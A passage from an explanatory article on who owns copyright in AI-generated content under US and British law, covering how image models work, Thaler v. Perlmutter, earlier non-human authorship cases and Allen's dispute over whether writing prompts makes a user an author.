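# Who owns copyright in AI-generated content in common-law countries

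## What does copyright protect, and who normally owns it?

Copyright is the legal right to control the copying of a creative work, such as a story, a song, a picture or a computer program. Generative AI models, the software behind services like ChatGPT and Midjourney, can now produce all of these from a short written instruction. OpenAI's image tools produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Who owns the copyright in such material, if anyone does, depends on the country and on how much of the work a person did. Under current US guidance, "in most scenarios, nobody owns the final product", the law professor Joseph Fishman told Alex Williamson for *AI and Copyright* (2026). British law, however, names an author for some works that have no human one. Several other common-law countries (countries whose legal systems descend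 from England's) have a similar rule, but Canada, Australia and Singapore do not.

A student might write a story for a picture book by hand, use an image model to generate twelve pictures from text prompts, and then substantially repaint one of them. If the student had written and painted everything alone, ownership would be straightforward. The generated pictures make it harder to determine, and understanding why requires some ordinary copyright law and a rough idea of how a model turns words into an image.

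### Automatic protection and its limits

Nobody has to apply for copyright. In the United States, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, it exists from the moment an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, such as a handwritten draft. A work is original if a human author created it independently and with at least minimal creativity. Other countries word this threshold differently. The owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute the work, and to perform or display it in public, and may license others to do so. For most works by an individual, the US term is the author's life plus seventy years. After that, the work enters the public domain, and copyright law lets anyone copy it.

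Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, lines, colours or notes that an author set down. It does not protect ideas, methods, procedures, concepts, titles or short phrases. For example, anyone may write a book about a child who befriends a whale, but copying another writer's sentences takes permission. Much of the argument about AI is over whether a user who describes a picture in a prompt has contributed expression to the picture or only an idea for it.

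Registration is a separate step that matters mainly in the United States. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in General* describes it as voluntary, but the owner of a US work must apply before suing for infringement, and must wait until the Office has registered the work or refused to. A registration made within five years of publication counts as evidence in court that the copyright is valid. An owner who registers before the infringement starts, or within three months of publication, can claim legal fees from the other side and statutory damages, which a court may award without proof of actual loss.

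The British Copyright Council notes that the United Kingdom has no registration requirement. Copyright doesn't depend on registration in the other common-law countries either, though Canada and India keep voluntary registers. American officials examine applications for registration, so they have to decide whether particular AI pictures qualify for copyright before any dispute exists, while a British judge considers the question only when somebody sues.

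### Subsistence, authorship and first ownership

"Who owns this?" usually combines three questions. The first is whether copyright exists in the thing at all, which lawyers call subsistence. The second is authorship, or who the law treats as the work's creator. The third is first ownership, or who holds the copyright when it first arises.

The UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* deals with authorship and first ownership in separate provisions. Section 9 defines the author as the person who creates the work, and section 11 makes the author the first owner of "any copyright in it". As the word "any" indicates, section 11 allocates existing copyright but does not create it. Section 201 of the US Copyright Act, as reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, similarly gives copyright "in a work protected under this title" initially to the author. If a picture has no copyright,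 it therefore has no first copyright owner, and a contract that purports to sell its copyright transfers none.

A work's author is often the first owner of its copyright, but not always, and the current owner may be someone else who bought the rights later. Owning the copyright is also separate from owning the physical object. Under section 202 of the US Act, someone who buys a painting does not get the copyright unless the seller transfers it as well. By the same reasoning, having the only copy of an image file does not prove who owns the copyright in the image.

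Authorship is also partly a legal construction. For at least some kinds of work, British law has long treated a person as the author for organising the work's production. Under section 9 of the UK Act, the author of a sound recording is its producer, and the author of a published edition's typographical layout is its publisher, even if they composed or drew nothing.

### Employees, commissions and co-authors

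Employment is the main exception to the rule that authors own what they create. In the United States, an employee's work within the scope of the job is a "work made for hire", and the employer counts as both its author and its owner. In the United Kingdom, the employee remains the author, but the employer is the first owner unless the two have agreed otherwise. Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Singapore, Hong Kong and South Africa have rules like the British one, with local exceptions.

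This difference affects how long copyright lasts and whether authors can reclaim their rights. The term of British copyright in an employee's work is usually still measured from the employee's death, according to the UK government's guidance *Ownership of copyright works*. Copyright in an American work made for hire instead lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. American authors who sign away their rights can, in many cases, cancel the agreement after 35 years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* notes that this right does not apply to works made for hire.

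Deciding who is an employee takes some judgement. American courts consider factors such as who supplied the tools and workspace, whether the hiring party could assign other projects, and how it handled pay, benefits and tax. British courts ask whether the person worked under a contract of service, as staff do, or a contract for services, as freelancers do. An employer does not own the copyright in a work just because an employee made it during working hours.

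Someone who commissions a work does not normally own its copyright. A couple who hire a wedding photographer in the UK get prints, but the photographer keeps the copyright unless a written contract assigns it. If the contract does not address copyright, a court may find an implied licence, which lets the customer use the work only for the purpose of the commission. Section 5 of the Copyright Act 1911, which is still in the Irish Statute Book, already required a signed written assignment, and the Act reached self-governing dominions of the British Empire as well as the United Kingdom. US law also requires a signed written transfer. It lets the parties agree in writing that a commission is a work made for hire, but only for nine kinds of work. One is the "supplementary work", which can include illustrations for another author's text. In New Zealand, by contrast, a person who commissions and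 pays for a drawing or a computer program is normally the first owner of its copyright.

In American law, someone who pays for a work does not become its author just by supplying ideas for it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) cites *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, in which a nonprofit organisation conceived of a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The Supreme Court held that the artist was an author because he had sketched the design and executed it. The federal appeals court in the same case explained that commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed suggestions and directions did not make the organisation a joint author, because such contributions are ideas.

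In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, the court reached the opposite result. A man had given a printer detailed directions for preparing a compiled map, and the court held that the man was the author because the printer had only transcribed what he wanted. A person can therefore be the author of a work that someone else physically makes, provided that the other person's part is mechanical. Lawyers now apply both cases to AI by analogy, treating the model as the artist or the printer, although neither court was considering AI.

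When two people create a work together, they share the copyright, but countries define joint works differently. British law treats people as joint authors only if their contributions are not distinct from each other, and all the joint owners must then agree before anyone else may use the work. American law also counts "interdependent" parts as a joint work, if the authors intended to merge them into a single whole. If one person wrote a picture book and another illustrated it, Britain would normally recognise separate copyrights in the words and the pictures, while the United States might well treat the book as one jointly owned work.

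### From prompt to output

All of these rules assume that somebody determined the expression. The way generative models work makes it harder to say who or what determined the expression in their output.

A text model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* explains that the developer runs example texts through the function, checks how well it predicts each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Tokens are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks.

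When a user enters a prompt, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The system selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the passage is complete. Many systems select partly at random from among the likeliest tokens. Suppose the story so far ends with "the fox crossed the", and the model gives "river" a probability of 50 per cent and "road" 30 per cent. With the same prompt, the system might select "river" on one run and "road" on another. Every later calculation includes the selected word, so the two stories become increasingly different.

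Most research on image generation concerns diffusion models, which work differently. The software starts with random noise, which Midjourney's *Seeds* compares to the static on a television screen. A separate component converts the prompt into numbers, which influence the image at each step as the network gradually removes the noise. A standard run in Zhang, Liu and Hong's *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) used 50 passes through the network.

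Each new image needs its own starting noise. In an example from *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), generating five pictures of tulips from one prompt requires drawing five independent samples of noise and running the process from each. Some samples lead to pictures that fit the prompt well with little steering, while others lead to pictures that drift away from it even with strong steering. The noise also determines much that the prompt leaves open. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that it strongly influences the colour palette and the poses of objects, whatever the prompt's content, and according to *EliGen* (2025), it typically determines the layout in conventional models.

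Zhang and colleagues tried 100 starting points on one prompt about a kitten chasing a butterfly through a meadow. The best and worst runs separated early, while the image was still mostly noise. In the worst run, the network gave too much weight to the word "chasing" and distorted the kitten's legs. Newer models produce better-looking pictures, but the researchers found that they are still sensitive to the starting point and make errors that are easier to overlook.

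Users have some control over the randomness. The starting noise is generated from a number called the seed, which Midjourney users can set to any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If they don't set one, the software picks a new random seed each time. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* describes much the same arrangement. Repeating a seed in Midjourney's version 8.1 gives images that the company calls 99 per cent identical. But a seed makes a result repeatable, not predictable. Zhang and colleagues observe that a seed can typically be judged only after the whole process has run, and they designed their method to give a usable prediction sooner.

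Some image models predict a picture token by token, much as a text model predicts a sentence, instead of using diffusion. OpenAI declined to tell The Next Web, for *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), which approach its Images 2.0 model uses. Commercial systems also add steps between the user's words and the picture. ChatGPT wrote detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, an earlier OpenAI image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the system can search the web and reason from a basic prompt to a finished image.

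Users have also gained finer tools. The version that OpenAI released in September 2026 lets them supply a sketch as a visual guide, or comment on one part of a picture and have the model change little else. So it is hard to say in general whether users are gaining or losing control. A person decides very little of the picture by typing one line and accepting the result, but a lot more by sketching the layout and correcting the details.

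### The story, the eleven pictures and the twelfth

The student wrote the story in the picture book, so the student is the story's author and, unless an employment or enrolment contract provides otherwise, its first owner. The model's role in making the pictures does not affect copyright in the story.

If a human illustrator had drawn the twelve pictures from the student's descriptions, the ordinary rules would also settle who owned the copyright in them. The illustrator would be the author and, in most of these countries, the first owner, and the student would need a signed transfer to own the copyright. Because a model made the pictures, there is no obvious person to sign. It is an open question whether copyright subsists at all in the eleven pictures that the student left untouched. If it does, the possible authors are the student, who wrote the prompts, and perhaps the company that runs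 the model.

The student painted on the twelfth picture, which raises the question of how much of that image the student's copyright covers. Copyright may also protect the book as a whole, since the student chose the pictures and placed them beside the text. The answers also matter to a publisher that wants exclusive rights, a university that wants to know whose work it is marking, and a rival who would like to reprint the other eleven pictures without permission.

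## Can a machine be an author under US law?

A machine cannot be an author under US copyright law, according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). In that case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires every eligible work to have a human author "in the first instance". The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had told copyright officials that a machine made his picture on its own, so the court did not have to decide whether a person who writes a prompt and chooses among the results is an author.

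### The application and the refusals

Thaler's application to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* names his system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and describes the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". Thaler claimed the copyright for himself, as a work made for hire, on the basis of "Ownership of the machine". The form dates the picture to 2012, a decade before services like Midjourney brought image generation to the public. Thaler applied on 3 November 2018, though the appeals court gives the date as 19 May 2019, which the form lists as its "Registration Decision Date". The application is in Boyton, Hausken and Munnelly's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022), the government's file of documents for the case.

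The Copyright Office refused the application in August 2019 because no human had created the picture. Thaler's lawyer asked the Office to reconsider, agreeing that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" but arguing that neither the Act nor the Constitution required human authorship. The lawyer conceded that an AI cannot own property, and argued that the Office should list the machine as the author and give the copyright to the machine's owner.

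The Office refused again in March 2020, noting that Thaler had offered no evidence of human creative input. Its Review Board, which hears final appeals within the Office, also refused in February 2022. The Board rejected the work-made-for-hire claim as well, because a machine cannot enter into a binding contract (IPWatchdog, *Thaler Loses AI-Authorship Fight at U.S. Copyright Office*, 2022).

Thaler then sued. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), the trial judge, Beryl Howell, upheld the refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". Much of Thaler's argument concerned first ownership, or how the copyright would have passed from the machine to him. Howell thought he had to establish subsistence first, since without a human author there was no copyright for anyone to own.

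Howell relied partly on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court held that a photograph could have an author. The photographer had posed the subject, chosen the costume and arranged the light, so the picture expressed the photographer's own conception even though a camera recorded it. Howell read the case as showing that copyright can cover works made with new technology as long as a person has creative control.

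### The argument from the statute

The appeals court affirmed Howell's decision on 18 March 2025 (130 F.4th 1039). The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett examined seven features of the statute to see how it uses the word.

| Provision | What the Act provides | Why it does not fit a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, section 201(a) | Copyright belongs first to the author | A machine cannot own property |
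| Duration, section 302 | Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years | A machine has no life or death to count from |
| Inheritance, section 203 | After the author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise the right to cancel a transfer | A machine has no spouse or heirs |
| Transfer, section 204(a) | The owner must sign a transfer of copyright | A machine has no signature, and no legal capacity to give one |
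| Nationality, section 104(a) | An unpublished work qualifies whatever its author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither |
| Joint works, section 101 | Joint authors intend to merge their contributions | A machine does not intend anything |
| Machines, sections 101, 117 and others | People own, use, maintain and repair machines | A machine would be both an author and an author's tool |

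The court did not treat any of these as a condition that every author must meet. An author can be childless or stateless, and has not always needed the ability to own property. In the nineteenth century, American married women wrote books that qualified for copyright although the law barred them from owning the copyright. Millett relied on the provisions taken together, which fit human beings but would refer to a machine's widow and a machine's nationality if "machine" replaced "author."

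Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, replied in the *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that this list only reflects history. Most authors have been people, so Congress wrote rules about lifespans and families, but those rules do not show that it meant to exclude anything else. This is a reasonable answer to the provisions on duration and inheritance, because companies also have no lifespans or grandchildren, and the Act gives their works a fixed term.

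This argument is a weaker answer to the provision on ownership. Section 201 gives the copyright to the author at the moment of creation, and Thaler had conceded that his machine could not receive it. He therefore needed a second rule to pass the copyright to a person. British law has one for computer-generated works, as his lawyer pointed out. India's statute has a similar rule, and Thaler has applied to register the picture there. The only rule in the American Act that could have served this purpose was the one on works made for hire.

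Thaler also relied on a dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something". The court thought this definition too detached from the rest of the statute to be much help. Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* added that section 102(b) expressly excludes ideas, procedures, systems and several other things from copyright, but not the output of machines. But section 102(a) already limits copyright to "original works of authorship", so Congress had no need to exclude machine output if it was never a work of authorship, though the two sides disputed whether it was one.

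### Computers as tools

The court's second argument was about what Congress understood "author" to mean in 1976. Ten years earlier, the head of the Copyright Office had told Congress that computers were raising difficult questions of authorship. The crucial one was whether a person had basically created the work, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". In 1973, the Office wrote into its practice manual that a work must originate with a human.

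In 1974, Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), partly to study works that people create with computers. In its 1978 final report, the commission found "no reasonable basis for considering that a computer in any way contributes authorship". It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, calling it an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs, in the way the person directs.

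The report, however, came out two years after the Act. Millett answered that the report reflected the prevailing view in 1976, and that nobody in the published summaries of CONTU's earlier meetings had suggested that computers were authors. When Congress amended the Act's provisions on computer programs in 1980, after reading the report, it did not change the provisions on authorship.

CONTU's description of computers no longer fits well, since a user of an image model does not direct where each shape goes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggested that the commission's view might no longer be accurate and that Congress might reconsider the rule. But the court used the report as evidence of what a word meant in 1976, so it matters little for that purpose whether the commission foresaw diffusion models.

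Abbott objected that Congress had been silent about the Office's rule, and that courts should not read silence as approval. He cited *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, the sculpture case from the previous section, in which the Supreme Court refused to infer Congress's meaning from its silence about the word "employee". He also relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which held in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The objection has some force, because an annual report and a practice manual are rather weak evidence that the meaning of "author" was well settled, and there were few computer-made works to test it on. But the court's reading of the text does not depend on them, and the court cited *Loper Bright* itself before interpreting the Act independently.

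### Companies as authors

Thaler's best argument was that American law already recognizes authors that are not human. If an animation studio employs an illustrator to draw a fox, the studio is legally the author of the drawing. Thaler concluded from this rule that "author" cannot mean only a human being, and that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, which would make him the author of its picture.

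The court answered the first point by relying on the word "considered" in section 201(b), under which an employer "is considered the author" of a work made for hire. Millett reasoned that if Congress had thought companies were authors in the ordinary sense, it would have written that they "are" the author. Under the section, a human being creates the work, and the law immediately transfers the author's status and rights to the employer. In the studio example, the illustrator does the creative work and the studio gets the author's legal status. If a model draws the fox with no human contribution, there is no human authorship for the law to transfer.

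This reading depends heavily on the word "considered", and Abbott's reply brief cites two other passages that are hard to reconcile with it. The Act's definition of a "United States work" refers to authors that are "legal entities" with headquarters in the country. Its definition of an "anonymous work" covers works on which "no natural person is identified as author". The appeals court's opinion does not discuss either passage.

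The first passage is hard to reconcile with Millett's statement that Congress avoided using "author" by itself for non-human entities. But it helps Thaler less than it seems to, because a company is a legal entity that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, and the Creativity Machine is not. The second passage concerns whether a work names its author, so it applies to a novelist who publishes anonymously at least as well as it does to a machine.

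Thaler's claim to be the machine's employer failed because the court held that a work made for hire must still be a work of authorship, and so must have a human creator. Howell had also noted that the Act's definition of such works refers either to an employee and "his or her employment" or to a written agreement that both parties sign. Neither describes a person's relationship with software.

Thaler also claimed ownership through accession, the property-law principle that the owner of a thing can own what it produces. Government lawyers replied in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) that owning the machine might give Thaler the physical copies it makes, but not the copyright in them.

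### Rewarding machine output

Thaler also argued that the law ought to protect machine output even if the statute was unclear. His lawyer had acknowledged to the Copyright Office in 2019 that an AI does not respond to financial incentives, but the people who build and own one do, and copyright in its output would make it worth more to them. The lawyer warned that the Office's rule would also reward dishonesty, since anyone with a valuable machine-made picture could claim to have made it themselves. The Office knew how Thaler's picture was made only because he had disclosed it.

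Several academics supported Stephen Thaler when he went to the Supreme Court. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid, Lawrence Lessig and others argued that excluding AI-created works from copyright "threatens the foundations of American creativity, innovation, and economic growth", according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025).

The appeals court had already answered in part that people can still get copyright in what they create with AI's assistance, so they still have a reason to use it. This does not help an owner whose machine works alone, or deal with the problem of false claims. The court's main reply was that Congress should decide such questions. Millett accepted that people might one day build machines that respond to economic incentives, and gave Data, the android in *Star Trek*, as an example. She wrote that Congress and the Copyright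 Office would have "time enough" to deal with that if it happened.

### Spirits, a garden and a monkey

American courts had already considered works that people attributed to spirits, nature and an animal. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), a foundation sued a woman for copying a book that both sides believed to be the work of celestial beings. Judge Mary Schroeder acknowledged that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship" (quoted in Garmisa, *Celestial copyright case comes down to creativity*). But her court, the federal appeals court for the western states, did require some human creativity, and found enough in how people chose the questions for the celestial beings and selected and arranged the answers.

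The foundation therefore won the appeal. The case supports a human authorship requirement, but people can meet it by organising material they do not claim to have written.

Two other spirit cases that Howell discusses fit this pattern. In one, a woman filled nearly thirty notebooks with words that she believed a "Voice" had dictated, then edited them into a book with two collaborators. The court found a valid copyright because the editing was creative. In the other, decided in 1941, a man said he had transcribed letters from a spirit named Phylos the Thibetan. He sued someone who had used the same messages and lost, because he had not accused that person of copying his style or arrangement.

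In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a garden owed its form to the forces of nature and had no copyright, although a person had planned the initial arrangement of the plants. The court wrote that "authors of copyrightable works must be human", which is the clearest earlier statement of the rule. The claimed author was a person who had started a process and did not control how it turned out, so *Kelley* is a closer comparison for someone who prompts a model than for Thaler, who said that his machine had done everything.

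The best-known case, whose significance is easy to overstate, arose from photographs that a crested macaque named Naruto took of himself in 2011 with a camera that photographer David Slater had left unattended in Indonesia. After Slater published them, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued him on the monkey's behalf. The parties settled, and Slater agreed to give 25 per cent of future revenue from the photo to charities that protect the monkeys and their habitat, according to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case*.

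The appeals court ruled anyway, in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the monkey had alleged enough harm to meet the Constitution's requirements for bringing a lawsuit. But the suit failed because the Copyright Act does not authorise animals to sue. The court did not decide whether copyright existed in the photographs or whether Slater might own it.

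None of these courts considered a computer-made work. Together, their decisions make Thaler's position look unusual, since he could not cite any decision recognising copyright in a work of non-human origin. They give less guidance on how much a person must do to become the author of something that a machine or a natural process helped to make.

### What the Supreme Court did

In October 2025, Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether copyright can exist in AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", according to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The government advised the Court not to take the case, arguing that Thaler's application raised only the question of whether a machine can be an author, and that no appeals court had ruled that it can. The patent lawyer Dennis Crouch, in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*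 (2026), saw this as a strategic attempt to narrow the dispute and leave open the harder questions about human collaboration with AI.

The Court denied the petition on 2 March 2026. According to Vadum in *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI* (2026), the order was unsigned and gave no reasons, and no justice dissented.

By declining to hear a case, the Supreme Court does not rule that the lower court was right. It chooses which cases to hear and turns most away, often because the appeals courts do not disagree or because the facts make a case unsuitable. Some commentary nevertheless treated the denial as an endorsement. A law firm's note on Mondaq, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter*, claimed that it "does reinforce a foundational principle" of copyright law. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) more accurately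 states that the appeals court's opinion still stands and that the Supreme Court has not addressed it. Other federal appeals courts can still disagree with that opinion, although *Kelley* suggests that the one in Chicago would not.

### What the courts left open

The Copyright Office had argued that the Constitution itself requires human authors, because it lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors". The appeals court decided the case on the statute alone and did not rule on this argument. If Congress amended the Copyright Act to protect purely machine-made works, opponents could therefore still argue that the Constitution's copyright clause gave it no power to do so.

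The court also declined to decide whether Thaler was the author himself. In court, he said he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" and that he controlled it entirely. Howell held that this contradicted what he had told the Copyright Office and came too late, because a court reviewing an agency's decision must use the facts the agency had. On appeal, Thaler disputed that finding in only one sentence of his opening brief, and the appeals court held that this was too little to preserve the argument.

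Abbott later protested that Thaler had disclaimed only "traditional" human authorship. He correctly pointed out that Thaler had told the Office he was the machine's user and programmer, and that the phrase "without any creative contribution from a human actor" was the Office's. But Thaler's lawyer had mentioned those roles to explain why Thaler should own the copyright, and in the same letter had asked the Office to recognise the AI as the author. The letter did not describe anything Thaler had chosen or arranged in the picture.

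The judges therefore did not need to decide how much human involvement is enough. Millett wrote that the rule does not prevent copyright in work that people make with AI, and that the author must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". This does not establish that every user qualifies. In the same part of the opinion, she noted that the Copyright Office has refused to register some AI images even when the applicant named a human author, and she called disagreements over those refusals "neither here nor there" in Thaler's case.

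If the student with the picture book named the image model as the author of the eleven untouched pictures, the Copyright Office would refuse to register them, as it refused Thaler. If the student instead claimed to be the author because they wrote the prompts, *Thaler* would not settle the question.

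## Does writing prompts make the user an author?

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its AI report that writing a prompt does not make the user the author of the output, at least with the tools that were generally available in January 2025. No American court is known to have decided whether the Office is right. The artist Jason Allen, who entered at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture, has asked a federal court in Colorado to rule that the Office is wrong.

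### Prompts as instructions

The U.S. Copyright Office starts from the rule that copyright protects expression and not ideas. It accepts that a prompt can be copyrighted if it is creative enough, but that copyright covers the prompt's words and not the picture a model makes from them. To be the author of the picture, the user has to control how the idea becomes lines, colours and shapes. The Office found that prompts do not give that control and wrote that they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas".

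Its main example is a picture that its staff made with Google's Gemini. The prompt asked for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, followed by more than a dozen terms for the weather, lighting and framing. Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. It also filled in everything the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and facial expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the staff ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat.

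Newer models follow instructions better, so they are less likely to leave out the wood. But even a model that follows every instruction has to choose a breed if the user doesn't name one, and no description of a picture names everything in it. Prompts for music and text also leave choices to the model. The music service Udio tells its users that one text prompt describes an infinite number of possible tracks. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model chooses the rhymes and the words in each line.

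Some systems also rewrite the user's prompt before generating anything, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3. The Office thought this further weakened the user's claim, because the rewriting changes the form of the human contribution.

Most commentators agreed that a simple prompt does not make the user an author, but they disagreed about long, detailed prompts. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a user is the author if the instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect the user's original conception. Daniel Gervais, another law professor, was more doubtful but allowed for exceptional cases in which a prompt contains creative choices that are visible in the output.

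The Office's reply to them is rather thin. It concedes that a highly detailed prompt could contain the expressive elements a user wants, and it accepts that people who upload their own drawings keep authorship of whatever parts of them show in the output. It does not explain why sufficiently precise words could never work the same way. It says that "at present" prompts don't control what the system does with them. That is a claim about the software, not the law, and the Office says it might reach a different conclusion if the software changed.

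### Allen's picture

Allen used Midjourney in 2022 to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image of women in Victorian dresses performing opera on a stage. According to Law360's page tracking the lawsuit *Allen v. Perlmutter*, it was the first AI-generated image to win an award at Colorado's state fair.

Allen applied to register the picture on 21 September 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office describes what followed in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Allen named himself as the only author and did not mention AI, but the prize had made national news, and the examiner asked to see his prompts. Allen refused, because revealing them "could have the effect of explaining a magic trick". He instead described the kinds of things they covered, such as subject, genre, tone, use of colour, composition and era.

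Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, or about 2,500 in all. He picked one, used a "variations" feature to generate four more with a similar style and composition, and accepted one of those. He then enlarged it with Midjourney's upscaler, corrected flaws and details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

The Office refused the application in December 2022 and again in June and September 2023, according to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*. The examiner found that Allen's Photoshop work had added new creative authorship to the image, and the Office was willing to consider registering his additions if he disclaimed what Midjourney had made. Allen wanted to register the whole image, so the dispute is about the image Midjourney produced, before he edited it.

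Allen sued on 26 September 2024. In April 2025, his lawyer asked to withdraw from the case because he had not been able to pay all his legal bills. Judge William Martinez refused her request, and within days Allen had also hired Stephen Thaler's lawyer. Thaler told the Copyright Office that a machine had made his picture by itself, while Allen says he used a machine as his tool.

On 25 August 2025, Allen moved for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him on 3 September. The government answered in January 2026 and asked for summary judgment itself. Allen filed the last brief on 27 February, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which Thaler's legal team runs. McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, when the law firm Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting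 Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

A ruling might settle less than people on either side hope. Because Allen is challenging an agency's decision, the judge must interpret the Copyright Act independently but will defer to the Office on the facts, and may look only at the record the Office had. That record doesn't include the prompts. In court, Allen has described prompting for the Victorian dresses, a space helmet on each performer, the audience and a window with a view of the world outside. Government lawyers reply that he never told the Office he had specified the types of dress, the number of people or the background. They also argue that if Allen wins, the judge can only order the Office to reconsider the application, not to register the picture.

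### The client and the artist

The Office compares Allen to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one, but is not the painting's author. American courts have rejected similar claims many times, including the nonprofit's claim to the sculpture in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*.

In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she was not an author, because she had only described the kind of program her employer wanted. The case is probably the closest precedent for somebody who asks a model to write software. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. The court held that this did not make the builder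 an author either.

These cases differ from Allen's because another person had done the drawing or the coding, so the work still had an author when the judges rejected the client's claim. If the court rejects Allen's claim, Midjourney's image will have no author. A judge might reasonably hesitate to extend the cases that far, but *Thaler* and the garden case, *Kelley*, show that American courts are prepared to leave a work without an author. The Office adds that a client can oversee a human artist and understand what the artist is doing, so the user of a model has less control than the client.

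*Andrien* is the precedent that could help Allen. In that case, the court held that a man was the author of a map that a printer had prepared on his detailed instructions. The precedent applies only if the other party does no more than "rote or mechanical transcription". The Copyright Office accepts that AI systems might one day follow a user's instructions that closely.

It argues that Midjourney was nothing like that in 2022, and relies on the company's instructions to users. The company advised users to concentrate on the main concepts and avoid long lists. It warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and that the software would randomise anything the prompt left out. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers in different shapes and shades of green. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears, one with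 an ear missing, and at least one that looked unhappy.

This is good evidence about Midjourney in general but less direct evidence about *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, because the Office could not compare Allen's last prompt with the image it produced. Allen has little basis for objecting to that, since he kept the prompts secret.

### Six hundred attempts

Both sides rely on *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory. The US Supreme Court held that hard work alone, which lawyers call "sweat of the brow", does not earn a copyright. A work needs some creativity from its author, but "even a slight amount will suffice".

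Allen emphasises how low that bar is. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his lawyer's argument that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" because "the Work literally won a state art competition". But the Office's objection was that the creativity in Midjourney's image did not come from Allen, rather than that the picture lacked creativity. The prize doesn't answer that objection because it doesn't help to show who made the picture, and under *Feist* copyright protects only the parts of a work that are original to its author.

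The Office also uses *Feist* to dismiss the 624 prompts as mere effort. It then treats the number as evidence against Allen, reasoning that someone who controlled the result would not have needed so many attempts. This inference is weaker, because a photographer may take hundreds of frames to get one good portrait and still be its author. Allen's earlier attempts matter if they shaped the final picture.

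The U.S. Copyright Office compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice. It says that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts had any influence on how Midjourney processed the 624th. A Christian publishers' association had told the Office that revising prompts is no different from dabbing paint on a canvas until the image matches the painter's vision, but a painter adds each dab to the paint already on the canvas.

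That is a fair description of the software, but it leaves out Allen, who could reword each prompt after seeing the previous result. It also fits his last step badly, because the variations feature worked from an image he had already chosen and kept its general style and composition. Even then, Midjourney controlled what changed, and Allen could only accept or reject each result as a whole.

### The camera

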